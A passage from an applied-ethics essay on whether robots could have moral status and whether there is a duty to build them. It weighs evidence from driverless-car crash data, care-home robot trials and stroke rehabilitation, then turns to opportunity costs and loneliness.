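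The third reply appeals to relationships. The disabled woman is somebody's daughter, and perhaps somebody's sister, and those ties may give everyone duties towards her. This approach has been important in disability studies. But a man whose family has died and whom nobody visits has the same status as a man with five devoted children. If status depends instead on being the sort of creature people have such relationships with, the reply becomes an appeal to kind again. If actual relationships determined status, they would wrongly give it to a machine that feels nothing but is loved by a patient, and deny it to a robot that could suffer but sat forgotten in a warehouse.

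In a note to *What do we owe to intelligent robots?*, John-Stewart Gordon accepts that relationships are highly important when we assess moral status but doubts that they are its foundation. His view is more plausible than the view that they are. A daughter has special duties to her father in hospital, and the nurses have duties to him because he is their patient, but a stranger with neither tie would still wrong him by hurting him.

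All three replies try to extend full status to humans who aren't accountable. If any of them works, accountability isn't necessary for full status, and the care robot's pain may count fully even if nobody can ever blame it.

### Korsgaard on importance

Christine Korsgaard, one of the best-known living Kantians, rejects premise 4, even though Kant based dignity on the capacity for morality. Sharkey (2024) notes in *Could a robot feel pain?* that Korsgaard takes a Kantian approach in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) but argues that all sentient animals have moral status.

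Korsgaard accepts that humans differ from other animals in being moral. She thinks only humans can ask whether their reasons for acting are good. But she denies that this makes us more important, because she thinks things can only be important *to* someone or good *for* someone. A woman's life is important to her and her friends, and a squirrel's life is important to the squirrel. To say that the woman is more important than the squirrel, without saying to whom, we would need a point of view that belongs to nobody.

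She also considers whether morality makes humans better than other animals. An honest nurse is better than a dishonest one, because standards of honesty apply to both. They don't apply to a squirrel, so it can't fall short of them. Ranking humans above squirrels for being moral is therefore like ranking chess players above people who have never played, because only the players have won games.

Korsgaard's positive argument begins with what people do when they choose. The nurse wants relief from her toothache, and she treats this as a reason to see a dentist that other people should respect too. Korsgaard thinks that the nurse thereby claims to matter as a being for whom things can go well or badly. The nurse needs reason to make this claim, but the claim isn't about her reason, because a toothache is bad for her as a creature that feels. Things can go well or badly for squirrels too, so the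 nurse can't consistently say that this matters in her case but not in theirs.

Critics may object that we sometimes have to compare the importance of humans and animals. If a fire breaks out on the ward and a nurse can save either a patient or the therapy dog, almost everyone thinks she should save the patient. This is harder to explain on Korsgaard's view, which doesn't let us simply say that the patient is more important. But we can explain it without appealing to accountability. The patient may lose more by dying than the dog would, and the nurse has a duty of care to him. If the patient were a two-year-old, who is no more accountable than the dog, the nurse should still save the child.

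Korsgaard's argument extends to robots if anything can be good or bad for them. It wouldn't give them a low status for lacking morality or a high one for behaving better than we do.

### Sentience and what it adds up to

DeGrazia argues that a being has moral status only if it has interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for it, and moral agents have obligations to it that respond to those interests. Tormenting a cat is wrong because of what it does to the cat. A car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither experiences what happens to it, so we can't do anything for its sake. DeGrazia concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, that is, able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He counts emotions as well as sensations, so a robot with no sense of touch would be sentient if it felt frustrated at getting a child to school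 late.

Frances Kamm challenged DeGrazia with the case of angel-like beings that are conscious and want to act in accordance with the moral law, but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. They would be moral agents without being sentient. DeGrazia tentatively says that stopping such an angel from keeping its word would not wrong it. If the angel minds failing, it has feelings after all, and if it doesn't mind, nothing can hurt it. He thinks much of the point of moral status is to protect the vulnerable. He accepts that a perfect, omnipotent God would therefore have no moral status, although people might owe such a God reverence.

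Many readers will find that hard to accept, and DeGrazia allows them to amend his view so that a conscious being with values also has moral status. The amendment still gives premise 4 little support, because the person who stops the angel interferes with something it is trying to do, whether or not anyone could blame the angel for failing.

DeGrazia separates moral status from two further kinds of protection. He calls a being a person if it understands its own life as a kind of story, and he finds it plausible that persons have rights that prevent others from sacrificing their most important interests for the common good. A person who can also act autonomously has rights to make her own decisions, such as refusing medical treatment. Young schoolchildren are persons but can't yet make autonomous decisions, so their parents may decide for them. A robot with a young schoolchild's abilities would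 have rights against serious harm, but its carers could make decisions for it for its own good.

Beings that can answer for their choices generally have a stronger claim to make those choices themselves. If "higher status" means only this, premise 4 is plausible, and accountable nurses have a right to run their own lives that the robot lacks. But that right doesn't give anyone priority for care. A seven-year-old also lacks the right to run her own life, and it would be terrible for a dentist to use that as a reason to give her less anaesthetic than he would give her mother.

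A sentient robot might never exist. Sharkey points out that scientists look for pain in animals by checking whether they have a central nervous system, whether an injury changes their behaviour and whether painkillers return it to normal. Robots meet few of these criteria. Some existing machines imitate only the reflex that makes people pull a hand off a hot stove, which is separate from the pain. One robot arm, for example, pulls back from a collision faster when its sensors send more signals. Sharkey sees little reason to think that anyone could build a robot that feels pain, because robots have neither nervous systems nor living bodies.

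DeGrazia is more open to the possibility of a conscious machine, because he thinks we don't know enough about how minds relate to bodies to rule it out. He finds two tests proposed by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner promising. In the first, surgeons would gradually replace damaged parts of a patient's brain with microchips and ask her whether anything had disappeared from her experience. If nothing had, the chips could apparently support consciousness, at least inside a human. In the second, an interviewer would ask a robot about things that are hard to grasp without having experiences, such as life after death, or whether two people might see different colours when they both say "red". The testers would restrict what the robot knew beforehand so that it couldn't have learned the answers from humans, which rules out testing a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet.

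If Sharkey is right, humans have a higher moral status than robots because we have feelings and they don't. Dogs and babies would then also have a higher status than robots, for the same reason.

### If robots become accountable

Defenders of premise 4 usually want to protect humans' higher moral status, but the premise does this only as long as robots aren't accountable. If accountability raises moral status, it should raise an accountable robot's too, and many of the philosophers discussed so far think a robot could be accountable one day.

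Gordon argues that once robots become full ethical agents, capable of moral reasoning and decisions, we are obliged to grant them moral rights. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that robots without free will and imagination certainly do not have rights. Gordon's disagreement with them is limited because, as he notes, they were writing about present-day robots and left open that later ones might become moral agents. If that happened, their reason for denying robots rights would no longer apply.

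Premise 4 can't put every human above every possible robot. Suppose the care robot becomes accountable and looks after a man with advanced dementia, who can no longer understand what he does. If being accountable gives a being a higher status than it would otherwise have, the robot outranks its patient. A defender of the premise can use one of the replies about infants to restore the man's full status, but then he is at best the robot's equal.

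A further problem is that accountability comes in degrees. A robot might understand its reasons better than we do and lose control of itself less often, so if status rose with accountability, such a robot would count for more than any of us. John Rawls offered a way to avoid this problem among humans. He thought that all people whose capacity for morality is above some minimum are equal, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. On this view, clever or virtuous people can't claim extra rights, and an accountable robot would have the same standing as an accountable human, however well or badly either behaved.

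Adding that accountability raises status only in humans, to avoid these results, would make the argument about free will unnecessary, because being human would then be what raised their status.

Bryson wants makers to avoid creating robots with moral claims on us, but DeGrazia points out that companies may not be able to choose whether they create them. Companies want robots that learn from experience and handle unexpected situations, and those improvements might eventually give a robot interests, or even autonomy, without anyone planning it.

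### What people count as essentially human

Many people nevertheless feel that morality is what makes humans special, and that feeling may get stronger as machines improve. Santoro and Monin (2023) studied this in five experiments with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into "shared" ones, such as using logic or language, which people think AI can also have, and "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality or beliefs, which people think only humans have.

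For the main test, Santoro and Monin divided about 800 people into two groups, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. One group read a piece called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable abilities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, including personality, morality and relationships. The researchers call this the AI Effect.

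An article about AI contains no new argument that morality is essential to humans, so some of the premise's appeal may come from wanting to keep a place that machines can't take. The premise could still be true, since people can believe something true for a poor reason. The participants also rated what makes someone human, not whose pain counts for more. A person might think humour is essential to being human without thinking that someone with no sense of humour deserves less medical care.

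Another survey suggests that people judge accountability separately from the capacity to suffer. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a survey in which 975 people rated 26 entities, including several kinds of AI. They rated ChatGPT no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock, but they held a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. That was the highest responsibility rating for any AI. The survey measured moral agency and moral patiency separately, and AIs got higher and more varied ratings on these measures, especially agency, than on their abilities to plan or feel. If people thought responsibility alone gave a being moral status, they would presumably be more concerned about what happens to the Tesla.

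A post from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) asks what people will do as machines acquire more of the attributes that now seem distinctively human. They might get used to having so much in common with machines, or they might keep finding new differences. In the second case, what they count as essentially human will depend on what machines can't do yet, and babies can't do most of those things either.

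## How much suffering do robots relieve, and what duty follows?

The obligation argument doesn't depend on whose pain counts for more. Its second premise, that robots could relieve a great deal of suffering, is a factual claim. Robots already drive people around cities, work in nursing homes and help stroke patients exercise, and researchers have compared outcomes with and without them. The benefits look large on the roads, modest and uncertain in nursing homes, and hard to detect in the best trial of a robot for disabled people.

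### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. By its own figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. That is a reduction of 82%, or about 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

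Waymo benefits from such results, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data. Its staff used the same method in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has also made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report scrapes that most people would never mention, so the researchers first worked out which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own injury figure.

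Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and sensors explain little of the difference.

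The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In Waymo's data, its injury crash rate varies less between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, than the estimated human rate, which ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reductions therefore depend heavily on the accuracy of the human estimates. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, though it counted all police-reportable crashes, not just those with injuries. Still, if human drivers crashed only half as often as Waymo estimates, its cars would have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

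Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Americans drive roughly 85 million miles for every road death, and at that rate we would expect only about three deaths in all the miles Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison. The figures also leave out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, is the right comparison if robots replace drivers in general. But a robotaxi often replaces a sober, experienced taxi driver, and Waymo knows of no public data on how often taxi drivers crash.

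Cheap taxis might also lead people to travel more. If a robotaxi mile carries 18% of the injury risk of a human-driven mile, the service still prevents injuries as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. Waymo replies instead that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, which is the wrong calculation. The service very probably meets the 18% threshold, even if some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. But the figure of 841 fewer injury crashes is right only if every robotaxi mile replaced a human-driven one.

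All these crash rates are for one company. Other companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers, but this doesn't show how often driverless cars crash. The evidence shows that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver, but not that every car a company calls driverless will be.

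### What waiting would cost

Even a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers will sometimes kill someone, and regulators could insist that companies wait until their cars are nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a simple model to estimate how many additional deaths waiting would cause. RAND is an American research institute.

In simplified form, the number of lives that driverless cars save in a year is

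*D* × *m* × *r*,

where *D* is the number of people who would have died on the roads without them, *m* is the share of miles they drive, and *r* is how much safer they are than human drivers. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 185 lives a year. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. The full model also allows for growth in travel and for improvements in ordinary cars.

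RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures for the United States:

| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

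On these assumptions, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. The one advantage of waiting is that drivers then switch to the new cars in 30 years instead of 40. But by 2040 the cars that launched early are just as safe as the ones that launch that year, and they have been spreading for two decades. In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, an early launch saved more lives in the long run.

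This sounds like overwhelming evidence, but the assumptions largely guarantee it. The early cars are already safer than people on the day they launch, and they improve by driving, so launching them sooner can hardly cost lives in the long run. (Bostrom's timing model for superintelligence is different in this respect, because there an early launch might kill everyone.) What the model adds is an estimate of how much is at stake, and that depends on guesses about the future. Kalra and Groves are clear that it doesn't predict how fast people will adopt driverless cars or how fast the cars will improve. (Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

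Present data suggest that self-driving cars are safer than in RAND's model but are being adopted more slowly. With about 80% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars are already much closer to RAND's "nearly perfect" than to "slightly safer", at least in the cities where they operate. If deaths have fallen as much as injuries, regulators there no longer face the choice that RAND modelled, because they would be waiting for an improvement from about 80% to 90%, a much smaller gain than the cars already offer. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars have driven less than 0.01% of that in total. In the formula, *r* is high but *m* is almost zero, so the cars have so far prevented very little of the suffering on American roads.

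Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry, so the best time to launch was probably between the two extremes. Something like this happened to Cruise. In October 2023, one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo carried on, so the damage was more limited than Kalra feared, but a company that launches too early can set back its own cars by years.

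Safer cars would also change who dies. If cars that are 10% safer replaced every human driver, 90 people would die for every 100 who die now, but some of those 90 would have survived if humans were still driving. A utilitarian will think this makes no difference. Someone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help may want a margin wider than 10% before the cars launch. But human drivers also kill innocent people, and Waymo's margin is already wide.

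### Robots in care homes

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, and it moves its flippers, opens its eyes and makes seal noises in response to touch and sound. Nursing homes use it to comfort people with dementia.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) report the largest and most careful trial in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents in all, to three groups. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off, making it a soft toy. In the other nine, they had their usual care. Researchers coded videos of the residents without being told how the other groups were treated.

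PARO did slightly better than usual care. Effects are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary. The trial's thresholds were 0.2 for a small effect and 0.6 for a medium one. PARO increased pleasure by 0.20 and reduced agitation in the videos by 0.12. A staff questionnaire about agitation showed no significant difference, although many staff didn't complete it. The benefits had gone five weeks after the sessions ended.

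Residents looked at the working PARO considerably more than at the soft toy (0.61) and talked to it a little more (0.29). But after ten weeks the trial found no significant difference between PARO and the toy in residents' pleasure, sadness, anxiety or agitation. PARO had given more pleasure than the toy in the first week, so part of its appeal was probably novelty. Moyle and her colleagues concluded that a home with little money could use a soft toy instead, and that PARO should not replace time with staff.

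Later reviews are somewhat more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that pooled 14 studies of 1,256 people. Robots and lifelike dolls reduced agitation and improved mood, but made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or quality of life. In June 2026, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined six trials with 650 people and found a small to moderate improvement in symptoms such as agitation (0.44). But the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a moderate worsening (−0.42) to a very large benefit (1.30). The review also needs checking, because it attributes to another team a result with figures identical to one from Moyle's trial.

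Two trials of talking robots are encouraging but leave the cause unclear. In *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, Lim and Oh (2025) gave 33 people with dementia in Korea twelve 50-minute sessions with a robot called PIO. Their cognitive function scores rose by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 for 33 people who had their usual care. Twelve organised sessions of any kind might have helped, so the trial needed a comparison like Moyle's soft toy. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes the other trial, which introduced a companion robot called Kabochan to 103 nursing-home residents and later took it away. Their symptoms caused carers less distress while they had the robot and returned once it had gone. This is better evidence that the robot made the difference, but it also suggests that homes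 would have to keep using it.

Robots may do more good by helping the staff. In Japan, 30% of the population is 65 or older and nursing homes struggle to find workers, so the government subsidises machines that lift residents, help them walk, or alert staff when someone has fallen. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026), Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues used 2017 data to study how these machines affected staffing. They relied on the fact that some regional governments planned to subsidise more robots than others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with how the homes were run. Comparing homes that had robots with homes that did not could have been misleading, because well-run homes might both buy robots and keep their staff. If homes did better in regions that planned to subsidise more robots, the robots were probably the reason.

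The study covered about 860 homes. Those that adopted robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford University research centre where Eggleston works. All the growth was in staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time, so if the figures count people and not hours, the amount of care rose by less. The title's claim about care quality is also stronger than the study's conclusion, which is only that robots "may not be detrimental" to it.

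An earlier study by three of the same researchers measured residents' welfare more directly. They surveyed Japanese homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, tied residents down less often and had fewer cases of bed sores. Being tied down and having bed sores both cause suffering, so this is probably the best evidence that care robots relieve it. But in their summary for the Cato Institute, they also report that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and homes that bought robots may have been improving in other ways too.

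### Robots for disabled people

A robotic arm on a wheelchair can let someone who can't use her hands pour a drink without asking for help. Most studies of such arms are small and lack a control group, so they show what users can do with the arm but not how much better off it leaves them than other help would.

The strongest controlled evidence comes from rehabilitation. In a British trial published in *The Lancet* in 2019, Helen Rodgers and colleagues randomly assigned 770 people who had lost strength or movement in an arm after a stroke to three groups. One group trained with a robot that guided the arm, for 45 minutes three times a week over 12 weeks. The second spent the same time practising everyday tasks with a therapist, and the third had their usual care. After three months, 44% of the robot group had reached the trial's target for improvement, compared with 50% of the therapist group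 and 42% of the usual-care group. Neither kind of training was significantly better than usual care.

This is disappointing, but it doesn't show that robots can't help disabled people. The robot was supposed to restore the use of an arm, whereas a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm makes up for one that doesn't work. If it lets someone eat when she likes, she has gained something even if her muscles are no stronger. We can't say how large the gain is until researchers run a good trial of wheelchair-mounted arms.

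None of the robots in these studies needed free will or moral agency to help people. Waymo's cars avoid pedestrians because engineers made them good at it, and human staff can advise them in unusual situations. A monitor can call a nurse when a resident falls without caring about him. In Moor's terms, these machines are at most implicit ethical agents, with safety built into their design. So the benefits so far come from tools, and we can get them without building a servant. Formosa and Ryan may be right that a robot working alone on a ward would need moral judgement, but nobody has yet shown how much suffering such a robot would relieve.

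### Perfect and imperfect duties

Even if the best of these results hold up, whether anyone is obliged to build more robots depends on what kind of duty we have to help others. Kant distinguished perfect duties, which require or forbid a definite act, from imperfect ones, which require you to adopt a goal but leave you some choice about how, when and how much to pursue it. If you have promised to repay a loan on Friday, you have a perfect duty to do so, and you can't fulfill it by giving the money to charity instead. Kant's standard example of an imperfect duty is beneficence, the duty to help others. Someone who never helped anyone would violate it, but a person who volunteers at a food bank doesn't violate it by giving no time to a hospice.

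If beneficence is an imperfect duty, the obligation argument doesn't show that we must build robots. We ought to make the relief of suffering one of our goals, and building robots is one way to pursue it, but so is training nurses. An engineer who designs water pumps has done nothing wrong by not designing care robots. Singer's principle leaves us much less choice, but it requires us to build robots only if nothing else would do more good for the same money.

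The duty becomes more definite when someone has a special role, or when one course of action is clearly the best available. It therefore applies differently to states, firms and individuals.

States have the strongest duty, because they have already taken charge of the roads and, in countries like Japan, of care for the old. They don't have to build robots themselves, but a government that bans a car that would prevent four out of five injury crashes needs a good reason, since it is stopping others from preventing harm. States can also improve the evidence. IIHS wants a better system for monitoring driverless cars, and requiring every operator to publish its mileage would cost very little.

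No firm has a duty to go into robotics, but a firm that does so acquires perfect duties, such as not lying about its safety record and not putting a machine on the road that is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. These are duties not to harm or deceive people, and they apply just as strictly to firms that make other products.

Most individuals can't build robots, but they can choose whether to use them. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that once driverless cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, it will be wrong to drive, because a human driver will then be like a drunk robot. Their argument rests on the duty not to expose others to needless danger, so it leaves people less choice than a duty of beneficence does. The 93% fall in crashes that injure pedestrians gives it some support. But it applies only where people can get and afford a driverless car,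 so a nurse who works nights in a town without one does nothing wrong by driving home. Like Strawser's principle, the argument supports a duty to use robots but not a duty to invent them.

### What else the money could do

The opportunity cost of a choice is the best alternative you give up. If a care home spends its budget on a robot, its residents give up whatever else the money would have done for them.

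A robot's benefit can be compared with that of the care work the same money would buy. In 2017, Japan's subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), so a robot costing 200,000 yen got the full amount. Care workers earned 965 yen an hour on average, so 200,000 yen would have paid for about 207 hours of work, or roughly one hour a week for four years. A lifting machine that spares several nurses' backs every day could easily be worth more than that. The comparison favours robots even more where homes can't find workers to hire, and Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

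PARO does much worse, because it sells for around $6,000 and Moyle's trial suggests that a soft toy costing a tiny fraction of that has much the same effect on mood. A care home that bought toys instead could spend nearly all the money on something else, such as visits from a musician.

PARO compares even less favourably with spending outside the home. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated in recent years that the most effective health programmes in poor countries, such as those that prevent malaria, save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor could therefore expect to save a child's life for the price of one PARO. The robot seal might entertain dozens of residents over several years, but small, temporary improvements in mood are not comparable to saving a life. On Singer's principle, a donor who could fund either ought to fund the malaria programme.

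Driverless cars do more good than robot seals, but they have cost far more to develop. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in October 2024 alone. If malaria programmes could save a life with every $5,000 of that money, they would save about 1.1 million lives, the same number that RAND expected driverless cars to save in the United States by 2070. They could not spend the whole sum so effectively, because the cheapest opportunities to save lives would soon run out. But the first few hundred million dollars would probably do more good in malaria programmes than in any robot company.

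Waymo replies that it is privately funded, so society can support driverless cars without taking anything away from other safety measures. This is a good reply about investors' money, since investors expect a profit and would probably otherwise have funded another company, not mosquito nets. It doesn't work for public money, because a city that spends its road-safety budget on preparing for robotaxis can't spend it on speed cameras. *Costs and Effectiveness of Interventions to Reduce Motor Vehicle–Related Injuries and Deaths* (Ecola, Ringel et al., 2018) describes a tool that helps officials choose among up to 14 existing measures for a given budget. Driverless cars would have to compete with the best of these before anyone could say that a government had a duty to pay for them.

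The duty to build robots is strongest where it costs others least. If customers cover a robot's costs, as when passengers pay for rides, its benefits cost others almost nothing, and the main duty of governments is not to obstruct it without good reason. If a robot needs a subsidy, somebody has to show that the subsidy does more good than other uses of the money, and nobody has done so for most care robots.

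### Robots and human contact

Loneliness is one of the worst things about life in many nursing homes, and robots might make it worse. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in "In the Hands of Machines?" (2006) that robots can't meet old people's need for company and affection, because they don't care about anyone. They also expected homes under financial pressure to use robots to employ fewer people, which would reduce the contact residents already have. A resident may talk to very few people in a day, and one of them may be the person who mops her floor, so even a cleaning robot could take away a conversation. The Sparrows also thought that if a robot makes someone happy by convincing her that it loves her, she has been deceived and is not really better off.

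Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson were more hopeful in "Robot Caregivers" (2010). They judged robots by what they enable people to do and be, as well as by how people feel. A woman who can get to the bathroom with a robot's help doesn't have to wait for her son to take her, and he can visit because he wants to rather than because she needs lifting. Robots might improve human contact by removing some of the work and resentment from it. Borenstein and Pearson thought this would depend on how people designed and used the robots.

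The Japanese evidence so far supports Borenstein and Pearson on the main factual question, since nursing homes with robots employed more people. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, also found that as robots took over particular tasks, care workers shifted their effort to those that need a "human touch". If that pattern holds elsewhere, a resident may no longer talk with the person who used to check on her at night, but may have a longer conversation at breakfast.

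But Japanese homes are a weak test of the Sparrows' prediction. The homes in the 2017 data were all non-profit organisations, and the government sets minimum ratios of staff to residents, which legally limited how many nurses a home could replace with machines. A for-profit home in a country without such rules would have more to gain from cutting staff and less to stop it. The researchers also counted workers and tasks, not minutes of conversation, so they can't tell us whether residents felt less alone.

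The dementia trials also don't show that a robot can take a person's place. Moyle's trial did not compare PARO, a robotic seal, with a visitor. Even if a robot is better than nothing for a woman who would otherwise be alone, she may be much worse off if her daughter stops visiting because of it.

The Sparrows' objection about deception is weaker against most of the useful machines, because nobody thinks that a hoist or a bed sensor loves them. It has more force against companion robots, but a person with dementia who strokes PARO may enjoy it as she might enjoy a soft toy, without believing that it returns her affection. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a review, mentions the related worries that social robots infantilise patients and dehumanise their care, and notes that very few of the studies it covered discussed ethics.

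A government that subsidises care robots could guard against the Sparrows' main fear by requiring homes that take the money to keep at least as many staff as before and to record how much time residents spend with other people. If that time fell after a home accepted the robots, public money meant to relieve suffering would have made its residents lonelier.
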